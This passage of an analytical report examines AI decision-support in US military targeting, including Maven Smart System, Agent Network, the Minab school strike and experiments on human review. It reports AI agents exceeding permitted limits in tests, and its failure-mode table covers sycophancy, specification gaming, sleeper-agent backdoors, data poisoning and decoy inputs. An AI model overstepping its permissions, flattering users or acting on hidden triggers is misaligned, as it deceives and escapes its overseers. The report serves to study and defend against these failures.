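| Next 72 hours | About 1,000 | 333 |
| Remaining 34 days | About 11,000 | 324 |

The first day was about three times as intense as the rest of the campaign. Planners normally prepare opening strikes well in advance, so that day's total probably reflects preparation and the number of available aircraft and missiles more than how fast MSS can process a new target. MSS may have shortened the preparation, but the count can't show by how much.

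The comparisons with earlier wars also differ. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, described the effort as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. CSIS describes the first day's total as a tenfold increase over what was possible before MSS. If Cooper meant the number of targets, American forces had already managed more than half as many in 2003 without MSS. The tenfold figure may refer to how fast staff can process targets rather than how many the force can strike.

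Claims about time are even less precise. Stanley told Congress that MSS and the department's War Data Platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". In the same statement, he said that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral now at a think tank, told CBS News that the turnaround for the next strike was potentially under four hours. All three claims could be right if they refer to different parts of the process, but neither man said when the timing started and ended.

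None of these figures measures accuracy. DOD has released no misidentification rates for the campaign, so the percentages in the following example are invented. Suppose that without the software a force would have struck 1,300 targets and misidentified 5 per cent of them, or 65. With the software it strikes 13,000 and misidentifies 1 per cent, or 130. The number of wrong targets doubles even though the error rate falls by four-fifths. An assessment would also need the number of civilians harmed, because a strike on a correctly identified launcher can still harm people in a nearby house.

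CSIS argues that MSS can speed up decisions without making the analysis less rigorous. That is plausible, because staff who no longer have to collect data could use the time to check it. But they could also use the time to work on more targets, and it is not clear from the campaign figures which they did. Stanley told a conference in May that people and machines both make mistakes and that he wanted a team in which each compensates for the other.

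The White House claimed that every target was a legitimate military one, while news media reported the destruction of civilian facilities, including a school hit on the first day. Critics blamed too much reliance on AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Both the critics and DOD would need records of particular strikes to establish whether the software caused an error.

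### Agent Network

In the steps above, a person generally starts from a detection or a question. Agent Network, which DOD launched on 25 June 2026, is meant to look for things commanders have not yet asked about. Its AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options "within seconds", according to the US Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The CDAO runs the project with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. The two named contractors are Palantir and Lumbra, a newer company that makes software for coordinating agents.

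MeriTalk reports in *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* that the network's first uses will be military decision-making and "predictive targeting". Officials have not explained the latter term. It could mean predicting where a launcher will move next. A commander might then receive an option to strike a location the launcher has not yet reached.

Some doubts about the project concern the models. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argues that a language model performs a limited number of operations for each token, so it will produce false answers when a task needs more computation than its tokens allow. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites this July 2025 argument. The argument applies most clearly to a model working alone on a hard calculation, such as fitting hundreds of missions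 to a few tankers, but an agent can pass that calculation to an ordinary scheduling program.

The doubts about supervision seem more serious. A DOD intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network told Defense One that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge. The article adds that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. If one agent flags a radar signal, a second links it to the launcher and a third proposes the strike, an investigator would need a record of what each one received and passed on. DOD promises rigorous testing and oversight but has not published any results.

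### What "does not select" leaves out

The official announcement states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This is probably accurate in a narrow sense, since no agent orders an attack and a person chooses from what the agents present.

But targets are selected at more than one point. Suppose the agents scan 400 vehicles near the river and present five as possible targets, and the commander approves three. The software has in effect already ruled out 395 vehicles before the commander chooses. If the agents scored the launcher just below the cut-off, the commander can't approve it because it was never presented. One of the five might also be a fuel lorry that supplies the village, included because it parked beside military vehicles, though the commander can still reject it.

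Human staffs filter both targets and courses of action, so filtering alone does not make the software autonomous in the usual sense. But to control the agents' filter, the commander would need to be able to see the cut-off, change it, and see what fell below it. DOD has not disclosed whether Agent Network lets commanders do any of this.

The time allowed for the decision also matters, because Agent Network exists to shorten the interval between a discovery and a response. This puts pressure on commanders to accept the first five options rather than ask about the other 395. Depending on how often they ask, commanders may have more control than the official statement requires or less than it suggests.

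### A permanent programme

On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered DOD to make MSS a programme of record, a formal programme with its own place in the budget, by the end of September. The NGA's imagery work, which is part of Maven, had already become a programme of record in 2023, according to *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026). Feinberg's memo moved oversight of MSS from the NGA to the CDAO and moved MSS contracts to an existing Army agreement. He wrote that the change would bring stable funding, rigorous testing and clear accountability.

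DOD signed a five-year contract for MSS worth up to $480 million in May 2024 and a year later raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. Its budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for MSS and the Joint Fires Network, a related battle management system.

DefenseScoop reported that Probasco considered the deadline aggressive for a programme that had grown so fast, and that a former senior official suspected security flaws. A week before the deadline, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) still described the transition as pending, and DOD does not appear to have announced its completion since. Even so, the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September, according to James Mazol, a senior research official. On 1 October a new licence opened MSS to all Marine Corps commands, including the reserves, on any network they are authorised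 to use. The earlier licence covered only selected commands, and only on the secret network.

NATO acquired its own version for its operational headquarters in March 2025. Filling a shared database is harder for an alliance than for a single country because each member decides which intelligence to release. Controls on what each user can see are therefore central to the NATO version. The XVIII Airborne Corps used such controls to bring NATO members into a 2023 Scarlet Dragon exercise.

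Unlike MSS, Ukraine's Delta began as a shared battlefield map for front-line units. Volunteers and the defence ministry built it to combine reports from drones, sensors and people on the ground, and later added video and mission planning. Both systems bring information and planning together, but Delta was developed during a war on home territory, where the soldiers who record a position in it are often close enough to check it. There seems to be no public test comparing how accurately the two systems identify targets.

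## How errors in staff data reach a target decision

Most records in a targeting system describe places that nobody on the staff can visit, so the staff rely on entries that other people made, sometimes years earlier, and repeat them in each new product. The American strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, is the clearest known example of what a wrong entry can lead to.

### The strike on the school in Minab

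On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, an October Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed. DOD has not published its investigation, so most of what is known about it comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters.

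The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence separating the two went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps to develop targets, still labelled the building as military when it passed the data to US Central Command. Officers there used that data to create the coordinates for the strike, according to people briefed on the preliminary findings.

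An American analyst had noticed the changes in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, says the analyst recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry, and the correction never reached the people who needed it.

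Several later checks could have caught the error. When DIA data is old, intelligence officers are expected to verify it against newer imagery, but the images they used were reportedly seven years old. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* relays a CNN report that the targeting systems carried warnings about outdated records. Senior commanders approved some of the targets anyway, to save time. Aydogan (2026) reported in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, which left fixed sites largely unverified. If hundreds of records carried the same warning, it would not have helped commanders much to find the dangerous ones.

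*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, summarises a fuller reconstruction that Bloomberg published in September. Diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war, and staff had only days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets. Imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the site, and confidence that it was military stayed high throughout. DOD had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team looked at the site.

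No public evidence establishes that AI chose the school. In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had examined AI models and other software, but that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former officials who thought the compound probably came from a target list that the US had compiled over decades. MSS reportedly helped to generate and rank targets during the campaign, but that does not show how the school became a target.

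Bloomberg's sources described a different problem involving AI, saying that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on MSS and expected it to detect old or conflicting intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* likewise reports no evidence of a malfunction.

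The March and September accounts are compatible. People created the wrong entry and failed to correct it, and others may have checked it less carefully because they thought the software had already checked it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warned in July that staff who believe an AI-DSS "already cross-checks everything" may put less effort into checking for themselves. It is unclear how much this mattered in Minab compared with the rush or the lost note. Central Command received the findings of an independent investigation in April, according to CNN's report on KEYT. But by 22 November DOD had still not officially named a cause, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which cites The Atlantic.

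In 1999, long before MSS, the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the air strike killed three Chinese citizens.

### Old copies and shared databases

A planner using an old copy of a list can also miss a correct update. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a site that staff move from the prioritised target list to the no-strike list. A planner with an old version of either list could still send aircraft to attack the site.

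Suppose a planner copies the target list and the no-strike list from another network at 08:00. At 09:00 an intelligence officer learns that a warehouse now houses a clinic and updates both original lists. At 11:00 the planner, still using the copies, assigns a bomb to the warehouse. The copies agree with each other, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. The only visible sign is the time they were made. To catch the mistake, somebody has to check the target against the current no-strike list before the order goes out, and ideally again before the aircraft releases the bomb.

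A shared database would solve this problem, because the officer's change would reach the planner at once. This works only while people use the database itself. If the planner exports the list to a slide for the morning briefing, the slide becomes another copy that can go out of date.

Suppose instead that the clinic is already on the no-strike list, and an officer deletes it by mistake while removing another clinic that has closed. In a shared database, every headquarters loses the entry at the same time. With separate copies, the outdated list that was dangerous in the first case would still show the clinic, and the difference might lead someone to ask what had happened.

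A shared database should keep earlier versions and alert users when a protected place changes status. Software could also prevent users from deleting an entry from the no-strike list until the combatant commander's approval is on file.

Connecting more databases would not have been enough in Minab. The analyst's note would also have had to trigger a change to the building's label, or at least a hold on the target until someone had read it. Otherwise, the note might have been attached to the entry while the building was still labelled "military".

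### Five steps and one source

Small error rates add up when a fact passes through many hands. Suppose one person records a building's use, and others summarise it, enter it in a target folder, estimate the collateral damage and prepare the strike package. If each of these five steps is right 98 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.90, or 90 per cent.

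In a list of 1,000 targets, about 96 would contain at least one error if errors were independent, meaning that a mistake at one step does not make a mistake at another more or less likely. Errors in staff products are often not independent, because the products draw on the same record.

The table compares two ways of producing five documents that each state a building's use. In the first, each author uses a separate source that is right 98 per cent of the time. In the second, all five authors copy one record without error, and that record is also right 98 per cent of the time.

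| Result | Five separate sources | One shared record |
|---|---|---|
| All five documents are right | 90.4% | 98% |
| Exactly one is wrong | 9.2% | 0% |
| Two or more are wrong | 0.4% | 2%, and all five are wrong |

All five documents are more likely to be correct if they draw on a shared record than if they draw on separate sources. But an error in the shared record appears in all five, and nothing in them looks odd. With separate sources, most errors make one document disagree with the other four, which gives the staff a reason to investigate.

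Agreement between documents is therefore weak evidence if they share a source. A commander who reads five papers that list a building as a barracks should ask how many are based on observation of the building and how many on the database. If all five are based on the database, the last four add almost nothing to the first. This may help explain why confidence stayed high in the Minab case through so many reviews.

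Real cases usually fall between the two columns. For example, an imagery specialist may add a new photograph to the old record. A shared model can create the same dependence as a shared record. If one language model summarises five different reports, it may get the same local term wrong in every summary.

### Errors that models introduce

Language models can also add errors to correct records, for example by leaving out doubt. Suppose a villager tells a patrol on Monday that lorries at a farm may be carrying rockets, though he has not seen inside them. On Tuesday a model summarises this as "rocket lorries reported at farm", and on Wednesday another summary, based on the first, calls the farm a rocket storage site. The claim is now stated with more certainty, although there is no new evidence. A reviewer could notice this by opening the original report, and the software could help by keeping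 the source, date and level of confidence attached to each claim.

A model can also invent a fact. If an analyst asks which unit occupies a building and the records contain no answer, the model may supply a plausible unit number. Once someone copies that number into the shared database, it looks like every other entry. The best clue is that it has no source, and the database could reject entries without one. Some errors would still get through, because the model might cite a real report that does not support the claim. CSET warns that language models can present false information confidently and fabricate justifications for it, so someone has to read the cited passage.

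Image models, by contrast, mostly fail when conditions differ from those in their training data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a model trained on winter or European scenes that has to find tanks in a desert. A model trained on sharp images can also struggle with low-resolution ones. Air Force Times cites DOD data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old and may not describe current models, but they show how much conditions can affect accuracy.

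This kind of error is hard to see because the software can draw the same box around a misidentified object as around a correctly identified one. The model's confidence score is unreliable because it can be high even when the model is wrong. Analysts can do a more reliable check by labeling a sample of recent local images by hand and comparing their labels with the model's. They would need to repeat this when the season, the sensor or the enemy's camouflage changes.

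CSET offers commanders a broader way to judge what an AI-DSS can support, starting with whether the system's scope is clear. If a flexible system has no defined uses, staff may apply it to tasks that nobody has tested. CSET also separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. Software can calculate where a shell will land, but there is much less information for predicting whether the enemy will cross the river tonight, and some of that uncertainty will remain however good the model becomes.

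CSET next asks whether the data supports the conclusion. Data about war is scarce, and the placement of sensors often skews it. If drones film only the northern road, the enemy will appear to be concentrated there. The staff could mistake this for a pattern in the enemy's behaviour unless the map also shows where nobody has looked. CSET then considers the people and the software together, including automation bias and the temptation to rush decisions because the system seems easy to use.

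### Planted data and models with the wrong aims

Enemies can also plant errors deliberately. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Anderson-Samways list this among several ways advanced AI models could fail in military use. They write that researchers have observed the technical failures in experiments, and that these failures could plausibly affect operations. The table describes these failures and suggests a check for each.

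| Failure | How it starts | How it might show | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | An enemy corrupts the data used to train a model | Repeated errors about one kind of object | Test the model on separately collected data |
| Misleading inputs | An enemy feeds the system false signals or images during operations | Sources that are easy to fake agree, while others show nothing | Look for a source that the enemy could not easily fake |
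| Sleeper agents | Someone alters a model so that it misbehaves only when a trigger appears | Normal test results, then sudden errors in the field | Compare its output with that of an unrelated model |
| Specification gaming | Developers accidentally reward the wrong result | Easily confirmed, low-value targets rise up the list | Examine the targets that the system ranked low |
| Goal misgeneralisation | A goal that suited the training data does not suit the new setting | Advice follows doctrine but fails against irregular fighters | Ask specialists on that enemy to review it |
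| Sycophancy | A model tells users what they want to hear | Damage estimates fall when the user favours a strike | Repeat the question without revealing a preference |
| Escalation bias | A model favours tactical gains and neglects political consequences | Options become harsher under time pressure | Have policy staff prepare a restrained option separately |

None of these checks is certain to work. Sleeper agents are especially difficult because their hidden behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including testers' attempts to provoke it. All seven failures can reach the commander as an ordinary recommendation with a score and a list of sources.

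Planted data can also exploit the habit of trusting sources that agree. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of an AI-DSS that combines intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts about military movements. An enemy who wants the force to waste bombs could park wooden launchers in a field, broadcast false radio messages about them and post photographs from invented accounts. The three sources would agree because the same person planned them all. Drone video showing that the decoys give off no heat would be better evidence than many more posts.

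AI agents can also exceed their permitted limits. In 2026, leading AI companies disclosed that some of their agents had done so during tests. An agent that only needs to read records should therefore not have permission to change them.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also describe failures caused by people's habits. Staff may accept output that fits what they already believe, leave more of the reasoning to the software, and gradually lose the skill to make assessments without it. An officer who has never built a target folder by hand may not know which entries tend to be wrong.

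### How AI could reduce errors

The same technology could have helped in Minab. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can compare far more images and records than a human team. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Reviewers could also have had computer-vision software compare old and new satellite images of the site, although it is unclear whether anyone did. Albergotti's argument is plausible, but nobody appears to have published a test of such software on the Minab records.

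Some targeting experts want software to compare every target with public sources such as Google Maps and send any discrepancies to a person. After the strike, Palantir developed tools for MSS that re-examine the underlying intelligence and look for information that could disqualify a target. No public results show how well these tools work.

An invented example shows why such a check could be worthwhile. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets includes ten civilian sites that the database records as military. The software flags eight of them and misses two, which stay on the list. It also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990 targets, or about 50. Reviewers then have about 58 cases to examine. At half an hour each, this takes about 29 hours, compared with 500 hours for the whole list.

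Civilian use could be hardest to find at sites such as a village clinic with no website or an empty barracks that a family moved into last week. The lack of a public listing is therefore no evidence that a site is military. A check for civilian use also has to draw on information from outside the target database, because rereading a wrong entry would only confirm it.

Flagging old records is of little use if commanders can ignore the flags. CNN's account suggests the targeting systems already did this before the war. A stronger design would block a flagged target until a named person had reviewed new evidence and recorded why the target was still valid. Commanders would probably resist this during an opening assault, when they have the least time and the most flags to review.

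Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco accept that AI could reduce or increase civilian harm. They expect the outcome to depend largely on how well military and political leaders ensure the quality of the systems and of human oversight.

### What a decision record should hold

To find where an error began, an investigator needs to know what information each person and program had at the time. In March, investigators did not fully understand how the outdated data about the school had been sent to Central Command, or whether the DIA had newer information. A usable record would let them trace this without relying on people's memories. The table applies this idea of a record to the air-defence launcher parked near the village.

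| Entry | What the record would contain | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | The drone video, the reports on the village and links to the originals | Whether several products came from one source |
| Dates | When the drone filmed, and when someone last checked each fact | Whether the information was current at approval |
| Model version | The model's name, version and settings, with its input and output | Whether the same fault could affect other targets |
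| Edits | The original text, each change and who made it | Where a doubt disappeared or a number changed |
| Warnings | Each warning, who dismissed it and why | Whether anyone considered the problem |
| Approver | The person's name and authority, the time and the information on screen | Who decided, and on what basis |

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want DOD to designate one accountable person for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets or recommendations to use lethal force. They also want it to keep logs and the reasoning that models write out in ordinary language. That reasoning could help an investigator, but it may not match how the model reached its answer, so the record should also include the original inputs and outputs.

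The record of a fact's source has to move with the fact from one system to another. In the earlier fuel example, if the classified plan had cited the original report, a planner could have discovered that the vehicles in the report had driven on paved roads.

CSET recommends that units document flaws in AI systems and mistakes by their users, much as the armed forces already report accidents. These records could prevent further errors as well as explain past ones. If staff discover that a building's label is based on a seven-year-old image, they could search the records for every other target that depends on images of the same age and check them before the next strike.

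## What a human reviewer can check before approving a strike

DOD responds to concerns about AI in targeting by pointing out that a person makes every decision. The protection this offers depends on what that person can find out before approving a strike. In practice, several people share the work, and each sees a different part of the case.

### What each reviewer has to judge

Before an aircraft bombs the air-defence launcher near the village, at least four people may review some part of the proposal. The table uses the roles that American doctrine gives them.

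| Reviewer | Question to answer | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Is this a launcher, and is it still there? | The original video with its date, other sources, signs of civilian use |
| Weapons planner | Which weapon will destroy it with the least harm nearby? | The target's size and hardness, available weapons, the weather, the distance to the houses |
| Legal adviser | Would this attack be lawful? | The evidence for the identification, the casualty estimate and its assumptions, the expected military gain |
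| Commander | Is the attack worth it, and does it have to happen now? | The other reviewers' doubts, the alternatives, the cost of waiting |

Each reviewer relies on the others' answers. Suppose the software labels a timber lorry as a launcher, and the analyst wrongly confirms the label. The legal adviser reads "launcher, confirmed" and concludes, correctly, that attacking a launcher there would be lawful. The adviser could catch the analyst's mistake only by asking to see the evidence behind the label.

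The commander usually sees the least evidence and cannot redo everyone's work, but can ask which facts someone checked today, who disagreed, and whether a launcher near a village might soon move away from it. These questions may come too late, because AI can determine which options reach the commander, as Talbert (2026) warns in *The Triage Trap*.

### Confirming an output and examining it

A reviewer can confirm an output by checking that it is complete and looks plausible, or examine it by looking for evidence that it is wrong. The system may record the same click in both cases. An analyst can confirm a yellow box marked "launcher" in seconds, because the label makes a long vehicle look more like a launcher. To examine the label, the analyst might watch the video without the box, go back an hour to see where the vehicle came from, and consider what else has that shape.

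Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* makes a similar distinction between procedural and reflective judgement. Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) argues that a human in the loop can become ornamental, because rules that require one seldom account for that person's needs, skills and weaknesses.

To review a strike properly, a person needs time, independent information, competence and the authority to refuse. A reviewer who has an hour but only an old database entry cannot tell whether the entry is still accurate. One who has a fresh satellite image but little training may not recognise a playground in it. Even a skilled reviewer who spots the playground cannot stop the strike if a superior ignores the objection, as commanders reportedly did with warnings about old data before the Minab strike. Marijan also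 lists institutional support as a condition. Without it, an officer who keeps refusing targets may fear being passed over for promotion.

A reviewer can often test an AI system's claim about a target without inspecting the model's reasoning. If the software labels a building a barracks, a new photograph of children in the yard is strong evidence against the label. A critic in Responsible Statecraft argues that an officer who approves an AI-generated target verifies nothing, because nobody can inspect the premises inside the model. This is a good argument against relying on the model's reasoning, but as an objection to human review it is much stronger when no independent test exists, for example when a model rates a man as a probable militant because of whom he telephones.

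### How much time a reviewer has

Reviewers may have very little time to check each target. The Iran campaign had about 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, which would give a single reviewer 86 seconds for each. Twenty reviewers working in parallel would have about 29 minutes per target, but only if all of them worked for 24 hours without a break. To keep twenty on duty in 12-hour shifts, the headquarters would need 40 people for each kind of review.

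These figures are a limit and do not measure how long anyone spent. Staff prepare many targets months before a war, so most of the review need not fit into the first day. Early reviews go out of date, though, and staff reportedly had only days to assess the targets before this campaign. If 20 reviewers had worked 12 hours a day for three days, each of 1,000 targets would have received about 43 minutes of one reviewer's time.

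In a fictional scenario on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, a commander has 90 seconds to ask the legal officer a question about standards, check one point with a partner country's intelligence staff, and authorise a strike. It goes well, but the article attributes this to luck because the commander had to invent the procedure on the spot. Ninety seconds can be enough for two questions when other people have already identified the target and estimated the collateral damage, but it is far too short to redo either task.

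The quality of review matters as much as its length. Suppose 50 of 1,000 nominated targets are wrong. Reviewers who catch 90 per cent of the errors leave 5 wrong targets on the list, while those who catch 50 per cent leave 25. In both cases, the headquarters could truthfully say that a human had approved every target. DOD has not published what share of errors its reviewers catch, so the closest evidence comes from experiments.

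### Experiments on trust and distrust

Automation bias would make reviewers catch fewer errors. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

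People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with some background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the differences are modest, and changing the answer was sometimes right.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the first survey. The cadets took the same test later, in May 2025. They followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the public. These percentages are low partly because the AI's advice was correct in about half of the trials. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates are 8.3 per cent for the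 cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

The cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds without a time limit, they got 77 per cent right. The public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two answers, so they had good reason to take advice. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores. They think West Point's training may explain it but cannot prove it.

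The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and calls this algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a computer even when it is right. The figure probably exaggerates the distrust. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and four of the nine randomly assigned conditions used an AI adviser, so about 524 of these trials should have included AI advice. The study describes counting only trials in which the advice contradicted the cadet's first answer, but its count of 516 seems to include nearly every trial with AI advice. If so, a cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would be counted as having rejected correct advice.

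Better evidence of distrust comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), for which Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if they expected high collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants saw more detailed information, and the team found no automation bias. But being less willing to approve the software's targets doesn't mean a reviewer can tell which of them are wrong.

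In 2024, an Australian team showed 81 officer cadets 12 short clips each, in which a stranger carrying a weapon or something harmless, such as a camera, appeared near friendly soldiers. The cadets had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those of an AI vision system, and some of the labels were wrong. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report that the labels made no detectable difference. A fuller account by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, limits the finding to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they see. With only 81 participants, the team could also have missed a small effect.

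People seem to behave differently when they cannot see the answer for themselves. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 experiment, participants had to say which person in a group was a terrorist. Without advice, almost nobody chose person C. When the researchers said an AI had chosen C, 35 per cent also chose C, and one participant explained that "artificial intelligence does not lie". A reviewer looking at a database entry for a distant building probably has more in common with these participants than with the Australian cadets, who could see the camera in the stranger's hand.

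People distrust correct output for several reasons. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that one failure can make users distrust a system that is normally very reliable, and that people confident in their own ability may dismiss its advice unfairly. High stakes also make people more cautious about algorithms. This caution can be deadly when the software is right. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it. Excessive trust has also killed people. Patriot missile crews normally relied on the system's automatic settings, and in 2003 errors in its automatic identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

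In a single day, a reviewer in a targeting cell could accept a wrong "barracks" label and dismiss a correct warning about a clinic.

None of these experiments reproduces a real headquarters at war, and Bode notes that automation bias tends to grow under stress. There is also little evidence about senior officers. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI, but the survey does not show whether they catch AI mistakes.

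### Gospel and Lavender

The best-known claims about rushed review concern Israel's war in Gaza. Israel's Gospel system recommends buildings and other sites to attack, while its Lavender system flags suspected militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Gospel in November 2023 and on Lavender in April 2024. He relied heavily on current and former members of Israeli intelligence, most of them unnamed. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that some officers spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to check that the target was a man. That check could not establish whether the target was a militant.

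The Israeli military said that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It denied using AI to identify militants and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Mimran, an Israeli legal expert who has taken part in deliberations about attacks, told SIGNAL Media that a team of experts weighs the intelligence, risks, military gain and legality of an attack. The same article describes Gospel as a tool whose recommendations commanders may disregard.

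Both accounts may be partly true. A team could examine buildings carefully while a single officer hurried through a list of names, and some people may not have followed the rule requiring independent examination. Kahn and colleagues believe the reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong. They cite a December 2024 Washington Post article to argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. There appear to be no public review records that could settle the matter.

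A busy headquarters might want short checks because of the time longer ones take. Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, which three people could get through in a week. At half an hour each, it takes 18,500 hours.

The reported 20-second checks also seem inconsistent with the distrust that Israeli personnel showed in *Black Box Warfare*. A reader raised this under security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026), and wondered whether participants had behaved differently because researchers were watching. Or officers may have checked quickly because someone had told them to. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures instruct staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, senior leaders are at fault, not any individual's bias. Training junior officers to be more sceptical would not help much then, because they would still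 have to follow the procedure.

### Remedies for weak review

Training is the most common proposal. CSET recommends that staff who work on lethal operations pass an examination before they operate an AI-DSS, and that their units regularly renew a certificate. Ringquist and Thompson, who teach officers at a US Army staff college, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026) that any training with AI should include training against overreliance, because people who keep deferring to software may lose the habit of judging for themselves. The West Point results fit these proposals, but the cadets differ from the public in many ways besides training, so the results cannot show how much the training contributed.

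Reviewers should probably do some of their practice with the software switched off. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, a 2023 study of a classification task, participants who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after they stopped using it. A reviewer who has spent months looking at a model's labels may therefore be less independent than one who has never seen them.

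Better displays are a second remedy. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, so people respond to information about reliability. In the Israeli experiments, more detail made participants more willing to accept the software's information and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluation. Greater acceptance is useful only if the additional approvals are correct. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, and that designs work best when they make users verify the output themselves.

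A displayed probability can mislead even if it is accurate. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) warns that users may overlook how far a model's probabilistic logic differs from human reasoning about rules. If 1,000 targets each have a 90 per cent chance of being military, about 100 of them are not. A reviewer who assesses them one at a time may approve all 1,000 because each is probably military.

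A second reviewer with an independent source can catch errors that the first one missed. If the first catches half of the 50 errors and the second catches half of the rest, 12 or 13 remain. But if both read the same database entry, the second may catch none of the errors the first missed. Having the same 20 people do both reviews would also cut the time for each review from 29 minutes to about 14. New reconnaissance takes even longer, and a mobile launcher may leave before the results arrive.

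Refusal rates are easy to collect. A headquarters that refuses none of 10,000 nominations either has remarkably good nominations or is not examining them. But a plausible refusal rate is weak evidence that reviewers are catching errors. If 50 of 1,000 nominations were errors, a reviewer who refused 50 at random would, on average, stop only two or three of the errors and reject about 47 valid targets. Setting a target for refusals would make the rate even less reliable as evidence, since staff could meet it by rejecting whatever was easiest to reject.

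A more direct measure would be to plant known errors among the nominations in training and count how many reviewers find. This might also keep them alert. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Improving the software could therefore make reviewers more likely to miss the errors that remain.

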